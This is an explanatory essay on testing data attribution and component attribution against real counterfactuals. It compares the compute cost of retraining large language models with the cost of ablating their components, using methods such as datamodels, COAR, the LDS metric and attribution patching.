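# The cost of testing data attribution and component attribution against real counterfactuals

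## What does it mean to check an attribution against a counterfactual?

Attribution in machine learning is the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to its causes. Data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to that behaviour. Component attribution estimates how much each internal part of a trained model contributes to an output. Both make causal claims, which imply that the output would have been different without the cause. This case that did not happen is called a counterfactual, and researchers can often create it by retraining the model without the examples in question or running it with the part in question disabled. They can then compare the result with what the attribution predicted. Running a model once takes far less compute than retraining it.

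The models here are neural networks, long calculations whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values by repeatedly running the network on examples from the training data, measuring the error with a loss function, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Language models usually train in stages, with pretraining on an enormous body of general text followed by fine-tuning on a much smaller set, such as instructions paired with good answers. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and a forward pass, which runs an input through the network once, produces an output. A component is a part of this calculation, such as a single neuron, a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text) or a convolutional filter (a small pattern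 detector that slides across an image). Researchers choose how finely to divide the network.

Suppose a language model receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60%. A data question about this output is how far that probability would have fallen if training had left out 500 particular travel pages about Sydney. A component question is how far it falls if someone forces one attention head to output zero. The two answers are compatible, because the travel pages may have taught the network the association and the head may be where the finished network retrieves it. The component question is about the existing network, but the data question is about one that nobody has trained yet.

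### Two functions of the same form

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, gave the data question a precise form. They fix a training set S, a learning algorithm and one target input x, say a single test photograph. They then define f(x; S′) as the result of training a network on S′, some subset of S, and evaluating it on x. Every value of f costs a training run. So they look for a simple stand-in, g, that predicts the values of f without any training. The stand-in ignores what the examples contain. Its only input is a list of ones and zeros, v₁ to vₙ, in which vᵢ is 1 if example i belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not:

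g(v) = θ₀ + θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₙvₙ

The attribution score of example i, θᵢ, is how much the predicted output rises when we add example i to the training set, regardless of which other examples it contains.

To find the scores, Ilyas and colleagues drew random subsets of a fixed size (half the training set, for example), trained a fresh network on each, recorded its output on x, and fitted the θs by linear regression. They added a penalty that pushes most of the scores to zero, assuming that a prediction about one photograph will not depend on every training image. The output was the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any wrong label. Unlike a record of right and wrong answers, the margin also reflects how confident the network was.

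On image classifiers, a plain sum mimics the training of a deep network remarkably well, though there is no obvious reason why it should. On new random subsets, the predicted outputs and the average measured outputs had a Pearson correlation above 0.99, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a straight line. Ilyas and colleagues also used the scores successfully to choose which training images to delete. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, removing fewer than 200 selected training images (0.4% of the training set) made the retrained networks answer wrongly.

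Two years later Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, carried the construction over to the inside of a network. (Ilyas and Mądry had both worked on datamodels, so the likeness is no coincidence.) They start from one trained model, its set of components C and one input z. Their function f(z, C′) is the model's output on z after ablating the components in C′, where ablating means overriding a component's parameters, in most of their experiments by setting them to zero. The stand-in again takes a list of ones and zeros, with uᵢ equal to 0 if component i is ablated and 1 if it is left alone:

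g(u) = b + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates random subsets of components, records the output of a forward pass each time, and fits the ws by linear regression. In a ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, the components were 22,720 convolutional filters, so COAR split each prediction into 22,720 contributions and a constant. Here too, the scores were good enough to act on. The network had labelled a photograph of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, but it classified the photograph correctly after Shah and colleagues used COAR to choose three filters and ablated them.

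The two equations differ only in notation. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) developed a mathematical framework for data attribution and noted in passing that component attribution also fits it. The set then contains components instead of examples, and f is a forward pass in which the activity of the excluded components is fixed at a constant.

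The two fs are alike in form but measure different things. COAR describes one network, while a datamodel describes what a learning algorithm tends to produce, because each retraining yields a new network and these differ by chance alone. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that people often want to know how an example affected the specific model they have, and they make that question answerable by fixing the random choices in training. Component attribution has a complication too, because setting a filter to zero is not the same as never having had the filter.

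### Scoring the predictions

Anyone can produce a list of attribution scores, so researchers needed a way to evaluate them. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods then in use. Looking at the top-ranked training examples is a useful sanity check, but it is subjective, and two images can look alike even if one has little influence on the model's output for the other. Comparing the scores with an exact quantity, such as the effect of leaving out each example, is rigorous but can require too much computation to be practical. Testing the scores on a side task, such as finding mislabelled examples, gives results that may depend too much on the task.

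Their own proposal was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well an attribution method predicts the outcome of retraining. To compute it, one draws m random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query, which is the input under study. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores it gave to the examples in that subset. The Spearman correlation then compares the ranking of the subsets by predicted output with their ranking by actual output. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method's LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

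Park and colleagues justify adding up the scores by noting that the great majority of attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importances, either explicitly or through the approximations they use.

Here is a small case with five subsets, ranked from lowest output to highest.

| Subset | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
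| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The method ranks two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order and all other pairs correctly.

A score of 0.8 on five subsets is weak evidence, because 8 of the 120 possible orders would score at least that high, and random guessing would do as well about one time in fifteen. Park and colleagues suggest training 100 to 500 models for a usable estimate. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) say that the LDS has since become the standard metric for data attribution. Their definition compares the predictions with the expected output for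 each subset, averaged over the randomness of training, which in practice means retraining several times per subset. They say that this much retraining confines the test to small scales.

COAR's test works the same way, but with ablations instead of retraining. Shah and colleagues ablate new random sets of components, not used to fit the regression, and compare the measured outputs with the predicted ones using the Pearson correlation, which takes into account the values themselves and not only their order. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.74 when they ablated 10% of the filters, the same share as in the fitting, and 0.68 when they ablated 15%. For the ResNet-50, it was 0.65 with 5% of the filters ablated.

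The best rival method in that last setting, leave-one-out, reached only 0.34. It ablates each filter by itself, measures the change, and adds up the changes to predict the effect of a larger ablation. Each score is an exact counterfactual measurement for a single filter. But 5% of 22,720 is more than 1,100 filters, and the effects of ablating filters one at a time poorly predict the effect of ablating that many at once. So when someone reports checking an attribution against a counterfactual, readers need to know which counterfactual was used and whether it resembles the one the attribution is supposed to predict.

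The LDS also misses some errors that more retraining would not reveal, such as errors of scale. Karchmer and colleagues imagine a developer who pays data suppliers in proportion to their attribution scores and quietly halves every score to save money. Halving does not change any ranking, so the LDS would stay the same. They measure the squared error of the predictions instead, but they consider this insufficient too, because a given error may be the best that any additive predictor could achieve or may be far from it. They want to verify how far the scores are from the best possible ones.

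A harder problem is that some functions are not sums of separate contributions. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) give an example with four groups of training data in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. The model succeeds (output 1) only if it trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4; otherwise it fails (output 0). They score each group by its Shapley value, the average difference it makes over all the orders in which the four groups could be added. By symmetry, every group gets 1/4. The scores therefore predict 1/2 for each of the six possible pairs of groups, but four pairs succeed and two, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, fail. The predictions are all tied, so the LDS, a rank correlation, is undefined even though every score is the exact Shapley value. The arithmetic is the same if four attention heads replace the four data groups.

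This problem also occurs in practice. In retraining experiments with eight groups of data, Heidari and colleagues fitted several kinds of datamodel that allow for interactions between groups. One of these, a kernel method, predicted the outcomes for new subsets with a rank correlation of 0.738. When they reduced the same fitted model to one score per group and added the scores up, the correlation dropped to 0.386. A low LDS alone therefore doesn't show whether a method's scores are wrong or whether no set of additive scores would have done much better.

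### Predictions that avoid the retraining

Datamodels get their scores by retraining many times over, which is out of the question for a large model. The main alternative is the influence function, an old tool from statistics that estimates the effect of an example from a model that already exists. Imagine that each training example has a weight in the loss, 1 if it counts fully and 0 if it is absent. The influence function is the rate at which the output changes when that weight moves very slightly away from 1. In the form that Park and colleagues give, the score of training example zᵢ for a query z is

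τ(z)ᵢ = ∇f(z; θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ; θ\*)

where θ\* stands for the trained parameters. It is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which example zᵢ pulls on the parameters. The middle one is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the training loss curves, and it converts the pull into the distance the parameters would actually shift before settling again. The first factor, the query gradient, converts that shift into a change in the output for z. (Whether the result stands for adding weight or taking it away depends on a sign convention, and there is a constant factor besides; neither affects how the examples compare with one another.)

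An influence score predicts the effect of removing training data by extrapolating linearly from the slope at one point, so it cannot serve as ground truth. The classic derivation also assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. Karchmer and colleagues note that these assumptions often fail in deep learning, and when Park and colleagues put the influence estimators of the time through the LDS test, they did markedly worse than datamodels. A similar shortcut in component attribution estimates the effect of an ablation by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to a component by the change the ablation would make to that component. Anyone who doubts the estimate for a particular component can run the ablation to check it.

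Another family of methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, follows the training run step by step instead of working only from the final parameters, and so relies less on assumptions of convexity and convergence. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks such methods against a narrower counterfactual, in which one example is removed from one training step and the rest of the run uses the same data.

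### One problem or several

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue roughly that fields whose equations match should perhaps merge, in a position paper titled *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider feature attribution alongside data and component attribution. Feature attribution measures how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel) contributed to the output. All three kinds, they say, rely on the same few techniques. Some methods perturb something and observe what changes, for example by leaving out a training example or overriding a component's activity. Others use gradients. Others fit a linear approximation, and their table lists both datamodels and COAR in this group. The table also shows gaps. For instance, data attribution makes heavy use of the Hessian, but the table has no component method that does, and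 Zhang and colleagues suggest trying one.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that these are separate research areas which have benefited from developing separately and will continue to. This view has some merit, because each area has its own goals and points of comparison. Data attribution can be compared with other ways of selecting training data, and component attribution with methods for pruning a network to its useful parts. Zhang and colleagues grant that such comparisons are easier within a single field, but argue that viewing the areas together still suggests new research. Some later work has moved towards their position. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the behaviour of individual components back to training examples, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks,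 includes a chapter on training-data attribution.

Zhang and colleagues say in their position paper that counterfactual tests may be more rigorous than other ways of evaluating attributions, but that the computation they require often makes them impractical. They say this problem affects all three kinds of attribution. In their appendix, they describe data attribution as the worst case, because every perturbation requires retraining a model.

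## How much more does a retraining cost than an ablation?

We can roughly compare the computation needed for a retraining and an ablation by counting arithmetic operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing a token mostly means multiplying numbers by the model's parameters and adding up the results. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model from Meta, explains that this is because the backward pass has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training on one token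 therefore takes about 2N + 4N = 6N operations.

An ablation is a forward pass with some part of the network overridden, so on a prompt of T tokens it costs about 2NT. Retraining on D tokens costs about 6ND. The ratio is

6ND / 2NT = 3D / T

Doubling the model size N doubles the compute needed for both a retraining and an ablation, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio grows with the amount of training data and shrinks as the prompt gets longer.

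The formula leaves out the computation attention heads do to compare each token with the tokens before it. Kaplan and colleagues include this in their more detailed count, where it adds a fraction of about T/12d to the forward pass. Here T is the number of tokens in the prompt and d is the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token). For a width of 8,192, this adds 1% at 1,024 tokens but doubles the computation at 100,000, so the simple ratio is reliable for short prompts and only a rough guide for very long ones.

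### From four billion to a hundred billion

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Running it on a 1,024-token prompt with a component ablated takes 2 × 70 billion × 1,024, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Retraining it would take 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, which is as much compute as about 4.1 billion ablations.

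Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, so retraining either one takes about the same compute. But Gopher's ratio is only about 0.9 billion, because a larger model takes more compute to run and therefore to ablate.

Their paper also changed how developers divide a budget between model size and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule D is 20N and the ratio becomes 60N/T, so the gap grows with model size because larger models get more data. Many developers have since chosen to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run afterwards. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists two open Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and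 8 billion parameters, that were both trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smaller one.

The table shows the same formula applied to these models and to Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | One ablation (1,024 tokens) | One retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
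| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.9 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 4.1 billion |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 44 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 105 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.5 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10²³ | 105 billion |

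The two Qwen3 models have the same ratio although one is almost five times the size of the other. The parameter count also cancels for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. *ÜberWeb* counts only the active parameters when it estimates the compute needed to train them, and the same number determines the compute needed for a forward pass.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report for the Apertus model, puts the actual training run at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, 7% more than the simple formula gives, and around 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the specialised chips that train these models). The developers estimate that, with everything set up, the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At the same efficiency, one ablation on a 1,024-token prompt would take one GPU about half a second.

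### The price in dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars by dividing them by the number a GPU performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. They assume a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, of which pretraining uses 15% to 35%, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilization and $2.00 an hour, a dollar buys roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Retraining Chinchilla would then cost about $1.3 million and retraining Apertus about $15 million, while an ablation in either model would cost three hundredths of a cent.

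Frontier models are far more expensive to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training costs, has a median estimate of $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, and reached the same median by two methods. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates are very uncertain, and they count only the part of the hardware's cost that matches the share of its working life spent on the run.

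Retraining a model with some of its data removed would repeat the final training run, but at least not the research behind it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and basic research.

The company that built a frontier model can afford to retrain it once. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and a training run that cost as much as Grok 4's would be about 5% of that. But the run would give only one counterfactual, the effect of removing one particular set of data, and the company could spend the same money on a better model. Hoffmann and colleagues remarked in 2022 that it is typically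 only feasible to train such large models once.

Anyone with a modest research budget can afford to test data attribution on small models. To plan Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models. The smallest had 70 million parameters, and the shortest runs used 5 billion tokens. Training a model of that size on that many tokens costs about $5 at the prices above, and 500 such runs would cost less than $2,500. Small runs tend to use their chips less efficiently, so the true figure is probably higher.

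### Ablating every component

Testing component attribution takes little compute only when the number of ablations is limited. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) looks at what it takes to test all the components of a large model. It uses activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a different prompt. It also treats the same neuron at each position in the text as a separate component, or node, because a neuron may matter for one word and not for another. Counted this way, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion nodes on a 1,024-token prompt.

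Each patch requires its own forward pass. Kramár and colleagues give only the number of nodes, but the formula gives the total compute needed to map one behaviour on one prompt. At 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations each, 2.7 billion passes would take about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, or two thirds of what it took to train Chinchilla.

This is an upper bound, because a patch only affects the layers above it, at its own position and later ones. A program could store the results of the unpatched run and recompute only the part that changes. If the nodes are spread evenly over layers and positions, that part averages half the layers times half the positions, or a quarter of the pass. The sweep would still take about a sixth as much compute as the training run. Researchers usually want to average over many prompts, which multiplies the compute by the number of prompts.

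Ablating coarser components takes much less compute. In a model of Chinchilla's size with 5,000 attention heads, ablating each head once, at all positions together, would take about a millionth of the training compute. Kramár and colleagues point out that much published work patches large components on short prompts, where compute is not an obstacle. The sweep is also a smaller fraction of training compute when a model is trained on more data. For a model with as many neurons as Chinchilla but 15 trillion training tokens, the same 2.7 billion passes would take about 6% of the training compute.

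Testing combinations of components takes far more computation than testing them one at a time. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counted more than 79,000 connections between components in a model of only 2 billion parameters, even with whole layers and parts of attention heads as the units. Researchers often look for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that maintains the model's performance on a task. They can ablate 79,000 connections one at a time, but searching all the subsets for the smallest sufficient one is infeasible, and Sun notes that people use approximations instead.

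The fair comparison for a complete map of components is an exhaustive map of the data. If Chinchilla's training text came in documents of 1,000 tokens, leaving out each one in turn would take 1.4 billion retrainings. That is again about two billion times the compute needed to patch every neuron. An exhaustive data map is therefore infeasible, though an exhaustive component map would be possible with a very large amount of compute.

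### Attribution patching

Since most of the 2.7 billion nodes have almost no effect, Kramár and colleagues use a quick estimate to decide which ones deserve a real patch. One of their test cases pairs the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain", with a second prompt about Beijing and China. The true effect of a node is the change in the loss on the Barcelona prompt after someone overwrites the node with its value from the Beijing prompt. Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had proposed in 2022, estimates that change as

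(value on Beijing prompt − value on Barcelona prompt) × slope of the loss with respect to the node

Two forward passes, one per prompt, record the value of every node, which gives the differences. A single backward pass on the Barcelona prompt then gives all the slopes. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to four forward passes instead of 2.7 billion.

Like an influence function, attribution patching extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at one point, so it is inaccurate where the model's response is strongly curved. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways it misses important nodes.

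Saturated attention is one case where a linear estimate of a patch's effect can be far too small. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. If only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 8 on the original prompt, for a weight of 0.9997, and a patch changes it to −8, for a weight of 0.0003. The weight falls by almost 1. But the slope at 8 is only 0.00034, so the linear estimate for a change of −16 is a fall of about 0.005, which is nearly 200 times too small.

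The other failure occurs when a node's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the real total is 0.05. If a 5% error makes the estimate of the indirect effect −0.9975, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the real one.

AtP\*, their improved version, addresses both problems. For saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly for every patched score and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network, which takes less than two additional forward passes for all the nodes together. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks up the cancellation.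 In a model with 80 layers, the total is around 170 forward passes, which is more than 4 but still far fewer than billions.

The researcher then checks the estimates by patching the nodes themselves, starting from the largest estimate. Each patch takes one forward pass and shows whether a node only seemed important. This can still miss a node that was wrongly ranked near the bottom of the list, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining nodes and use a statistical test to put an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be. The bound holds only at a chosen level of confidence, but finding it takes far less compute than patching every node.

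In the AtP\* paper's experiments, plain attribution patching found the most important nodes with fewer forward passes than any alternative tested, and AtP\* improved on it further. Results on a pair of unrelated prompts from ordinary text were only somewhat worse than on carefully matched pairs. Nanda had speculated that attribution patching would do worse for large components such as whole layers, because replacing one is a bigger change and the model's response is less likely to be linear. This would be less of a problem in practice because a model has few enough layers to patch each one directly.

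Kramár and colleagues ran their experiments on models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, well short of the 70 billion in the example that motivates their work. They also tested few sets of prompts, often a single pair, because, they say, the ground truth takes a lot of compute. They expect the results to carry over to other language models but say they cannot rule out different behaviour at the largest scale. So the compute needed to check a method against every component pushes component research towards smaller models as well.

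### What a complete test costs

COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues, needs more than a handful of ablations but fewer than a complete sweep. It ablates many components at a time, so every forward pass gives some information about all of them. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 ablations for the ResNet-18, 100,000 for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944 components, which is between 2 and 22 ablations per component. Leave-one-out needs only one ablation per component, but it predicts the effects of larger ablations much less accurately.

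COAR also works on language models. Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components and fitted the scores with 200,000 ablations. For new ablations, the predicted and measured outputs had an average correlation of 0.83 when the researchers ablated 5% of the components and 0.89 when they ablated 1%. For the larger Phi-2, they grouped the weights into 55,552 coarser blocks and used 100,000 ablations. The correlations were lower, at 0.58 and 0.66. They could also have managed with fewer ablations. On the ResNet-18, using a fifth as many lowered the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.65.

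If COAR needed 200,000 ablations on a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, they would take about one twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. But the measurements apply only to that prompt. Shah and colleagues computed scores for 1,000 stories in GPT-2, and doing so for 1,000 such prompts in Chinchilla would take about 5% of the training compute.

Checking the finished scores costs less than fitting them, because estimating a correlation takes far fewer measurements than fitting a regression with tens of thousands of unknowns. A hundred new ablations on one prompt would be enough for a reasonable estimate of the correlation, and in Chinchilla they would cost about three cents.

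The corresponding test for data attribution is the LDS. With 100 random subsets, the fewest that Park and colleagues suggest, each half the size of the full training set, the test takes as much compute as 50 full trainings. For Chinchilla, that would cost about $66 million. For Apertus, it would take 300 million GPU-hours, or more than eight years on 4,096 GPUs running continuously. At Grok 4's price, it would cost about $25 billion, two and a half times what Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The test would cost even more if each subset needed several runs with different random seeds.

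Researchers can reuse the 100 retrained models to test any number of queries, with only a forward pass through each model per query, and to score any number of attribution methods. Ablations have to be run again for each new prompt. For one prompt in Chinchilla, the LDS test takes about two billion times as much compute as 100 ablations. For a million prompts, the ratio falls to about 2,000, ignoring the small amount of compute needed to run the retrained models. That is still a large difference, but the single-prompt ratio overstates it for anyone who wants to evaluate a method on many prompts.

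The compute needed for retraining affects how good attribution methods are, as well as how well anyone can judge them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, say that the usual tests take hundreds or even thousands of retrainings. They used only 50 retrained models per setting, on handwritten digits, small photographs and GPT-2 with a small collection of Wikipedia text. They then varied the methods' hyperparameters, the settings a user has to choose in advance. One of these is the regularisation term, a number added to the Hessian in an influence function to keep its inverse stable. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one version of the influence function. The best settings also differed between datasets and models, so a setting tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one.

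Poor tuning can mislead researchers about a method. TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced alongside the LDS, compresses gradients to save memory. Its scores got worse with less compression, even though that keeps more information. Wang and colleagues traced this to a regularisation term that was too small. With a better value, less compression improved the scores. They also propose a way to choose the term without retraining, and it worked across several standard benchmarks. Confirming that it worked still required retraining, so the benchmarks had to be small.

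In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which parts of a network give the most useful gradients for data attribution. They also lacked correct attribution scores to train on, which they say are generally infeasible to obtain, so they treated the top-ranked examples from an existing attribution method as if they were correct. This improved the results in their tests, but it depends on the existing method being roughly right. COAR doesn't need this workaround because it can generate 100,000 true measurements to learn from.

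### Access to weights and access to training

Besides compute, an ablation requires the model's weights and software that can override a component during a forward pass. Attribution patching also requires gradients, which anyone with the weights can compute. Shah and colleagues trained some of their models themselves, but they downloaded the weights of the ImageNet classifiers, GPT-2 and Phi-2, so they never had to reproduce anyone else's training.

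A retraining requires the training data, or enough of it to rebuild what the developer used, as well as the code that filters and orders the data, the settings of the training run, and a large enough cluster. Most developers who release weights do not release all of the data, code and settings. Apertus is unusual in this respect. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), its training and fine-tuning recipes are public, including the modified training software. An outsider would still need 6 million GPU-hours to repeat the run.

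When a model's weights are public but its training data is private, outside researchers can test claims about its components but not about its pretraining data, whatever their budget, because they don't know what is in the training set and so can't choose which examples to remove. Outsiders can run neither test on a closed model that they can reach only through a chat window or an API. The company that trained the model has the weights, the data and the code, and its main obstacle to retraining is the cost.

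## How many retrainings does one reliable answer need?

One retraining is rarely enough to test a claim about training data. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce models that give somewhat different outputs on the same input. If someone removes a training example, retrains once and sees a change, the change may come from the removal or only from the new random choices.

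With small image classifiers, the random choices often matter more. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained networks on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, left out each training image in turn, and repeated everything from ten sets of starting weights. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the removal had no effect. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs. If no removal had any effect, the p-values of a well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so most of the effects on the photographs could not be distinguished from noise. The averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49 when the starting weights stayed the same and only the order of the data varied. Each image also has an unusually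 large share of the influence in training sets this small. Nguyen and colleagues found few pairs with a consistent effect, and they advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

An ablation on a fixed model and prompt has no such noise because nothing is trained. Repeating a forward pass gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware, so two passes, one with the component and one without it, are enough to measure the effect. Researchers who want to know what networks of this design tend to learn would face the noise again, because they would have to ablate components in several separately trained models.

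### The part of the error that no method can remove

Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of a data attribution method into two parts. Let f be the output of a model trained on some chosen dataset, f̂ the method's prediction of that output, and E the average over the random choices in training. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

The first term on the right is the reducible error, the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome. A better method can reduce it to zero. The second term is the irreducible error, the variance of the outcome from run to run. It doesn't contain f̂, so it is the same for every method.

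Suppose the model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 60% is retrained many times without the 500 travel pages, and the probability now averages 52%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. A method that predicts 50% has a reducible error of 2² = 4 and an irreducible error of 3² = 9, for a total of 13. A perfect method would predict 52% and still have an error of 9. One retraining also isn't enough to tell reliably which method is better. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the result will be closer to 50% than to 52% about 37% of the time, which makes the worse method look better.

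The same noise limits the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. If outputs vary as much between runs on the same subset as average outputs vary between subsets, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the results of single runs. Averaging five runs per subset would raise this ceiling to about 0.9. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of noise to signal from how much the runs differ, and use it to calculate what the score would have been without noise. This improves the estimate of a method's average accuracy, but it cannot be used to measure the effect of removing one particular set of examples.

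### Counting the runs

Suppose the true effect of removing an example is one fifth of the standard deviation between runs, or 0.6 percentage points in the Sydney case. If we train one model with the example and one without, both outputs are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. That is seven times the effect, so the difference will have the wrong sign about 44% of the time.

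Averaging over more runs shrinks the noise, but slowly. With n runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) times that of a single run. A common standard for a reliable test is a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. This requires the true difference to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard deviation, so

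n = 2 × 2.8² / 0.2² = 392

The test needs 784 runs, 392 with the example and 392 without it. At about $1.3 million per run for Chinchilla, testing one data claim would cost roughly $1 billion. Testing the corresponding component claim takes two forward passes, so using 392 pairs of training runs instead of one raises the compute ratio between the two tests from 4.1 billion to about 1.6 trillion.

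The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. An effect as large as the standard deviation needs 16 runs on each side, but one a tenth as large needs 1,568. This is a good reason to remove examples in groups. It also makes single documents in a large pretraining set close to untestable, since each is a small part of the data.

### Fifty examples, 2,550 retrainings

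Researchers can still run such a test if the model and dataset are small enough. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran one to check their own method, a version of the influence function that stores training gradients in heavily compressed form. They compared it with LoGRA, an earlier method that compresses gradients less efficiently.

They used 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text to train GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and 487 other passages as queries. Before computing any attribution scores, they picked 50 training passages at random. They then chose 50 seeds, which are numbers that fix a training run's random choices. For each seed, they trained one model on all 1,024 passages and 50 more models, each leaving out a different one of the selected passages, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs.

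The measured effect of a passage on a query was the query's loss without the passage minus its loss with the passage, averaged over the 50 seeds. The researchers also averaged the attribution scores over the 50 full-data models. For each query, they computed the Spearman rank correlation between the averaged scores and the measured effects of the 50 passages. The mean correlation across all queries was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

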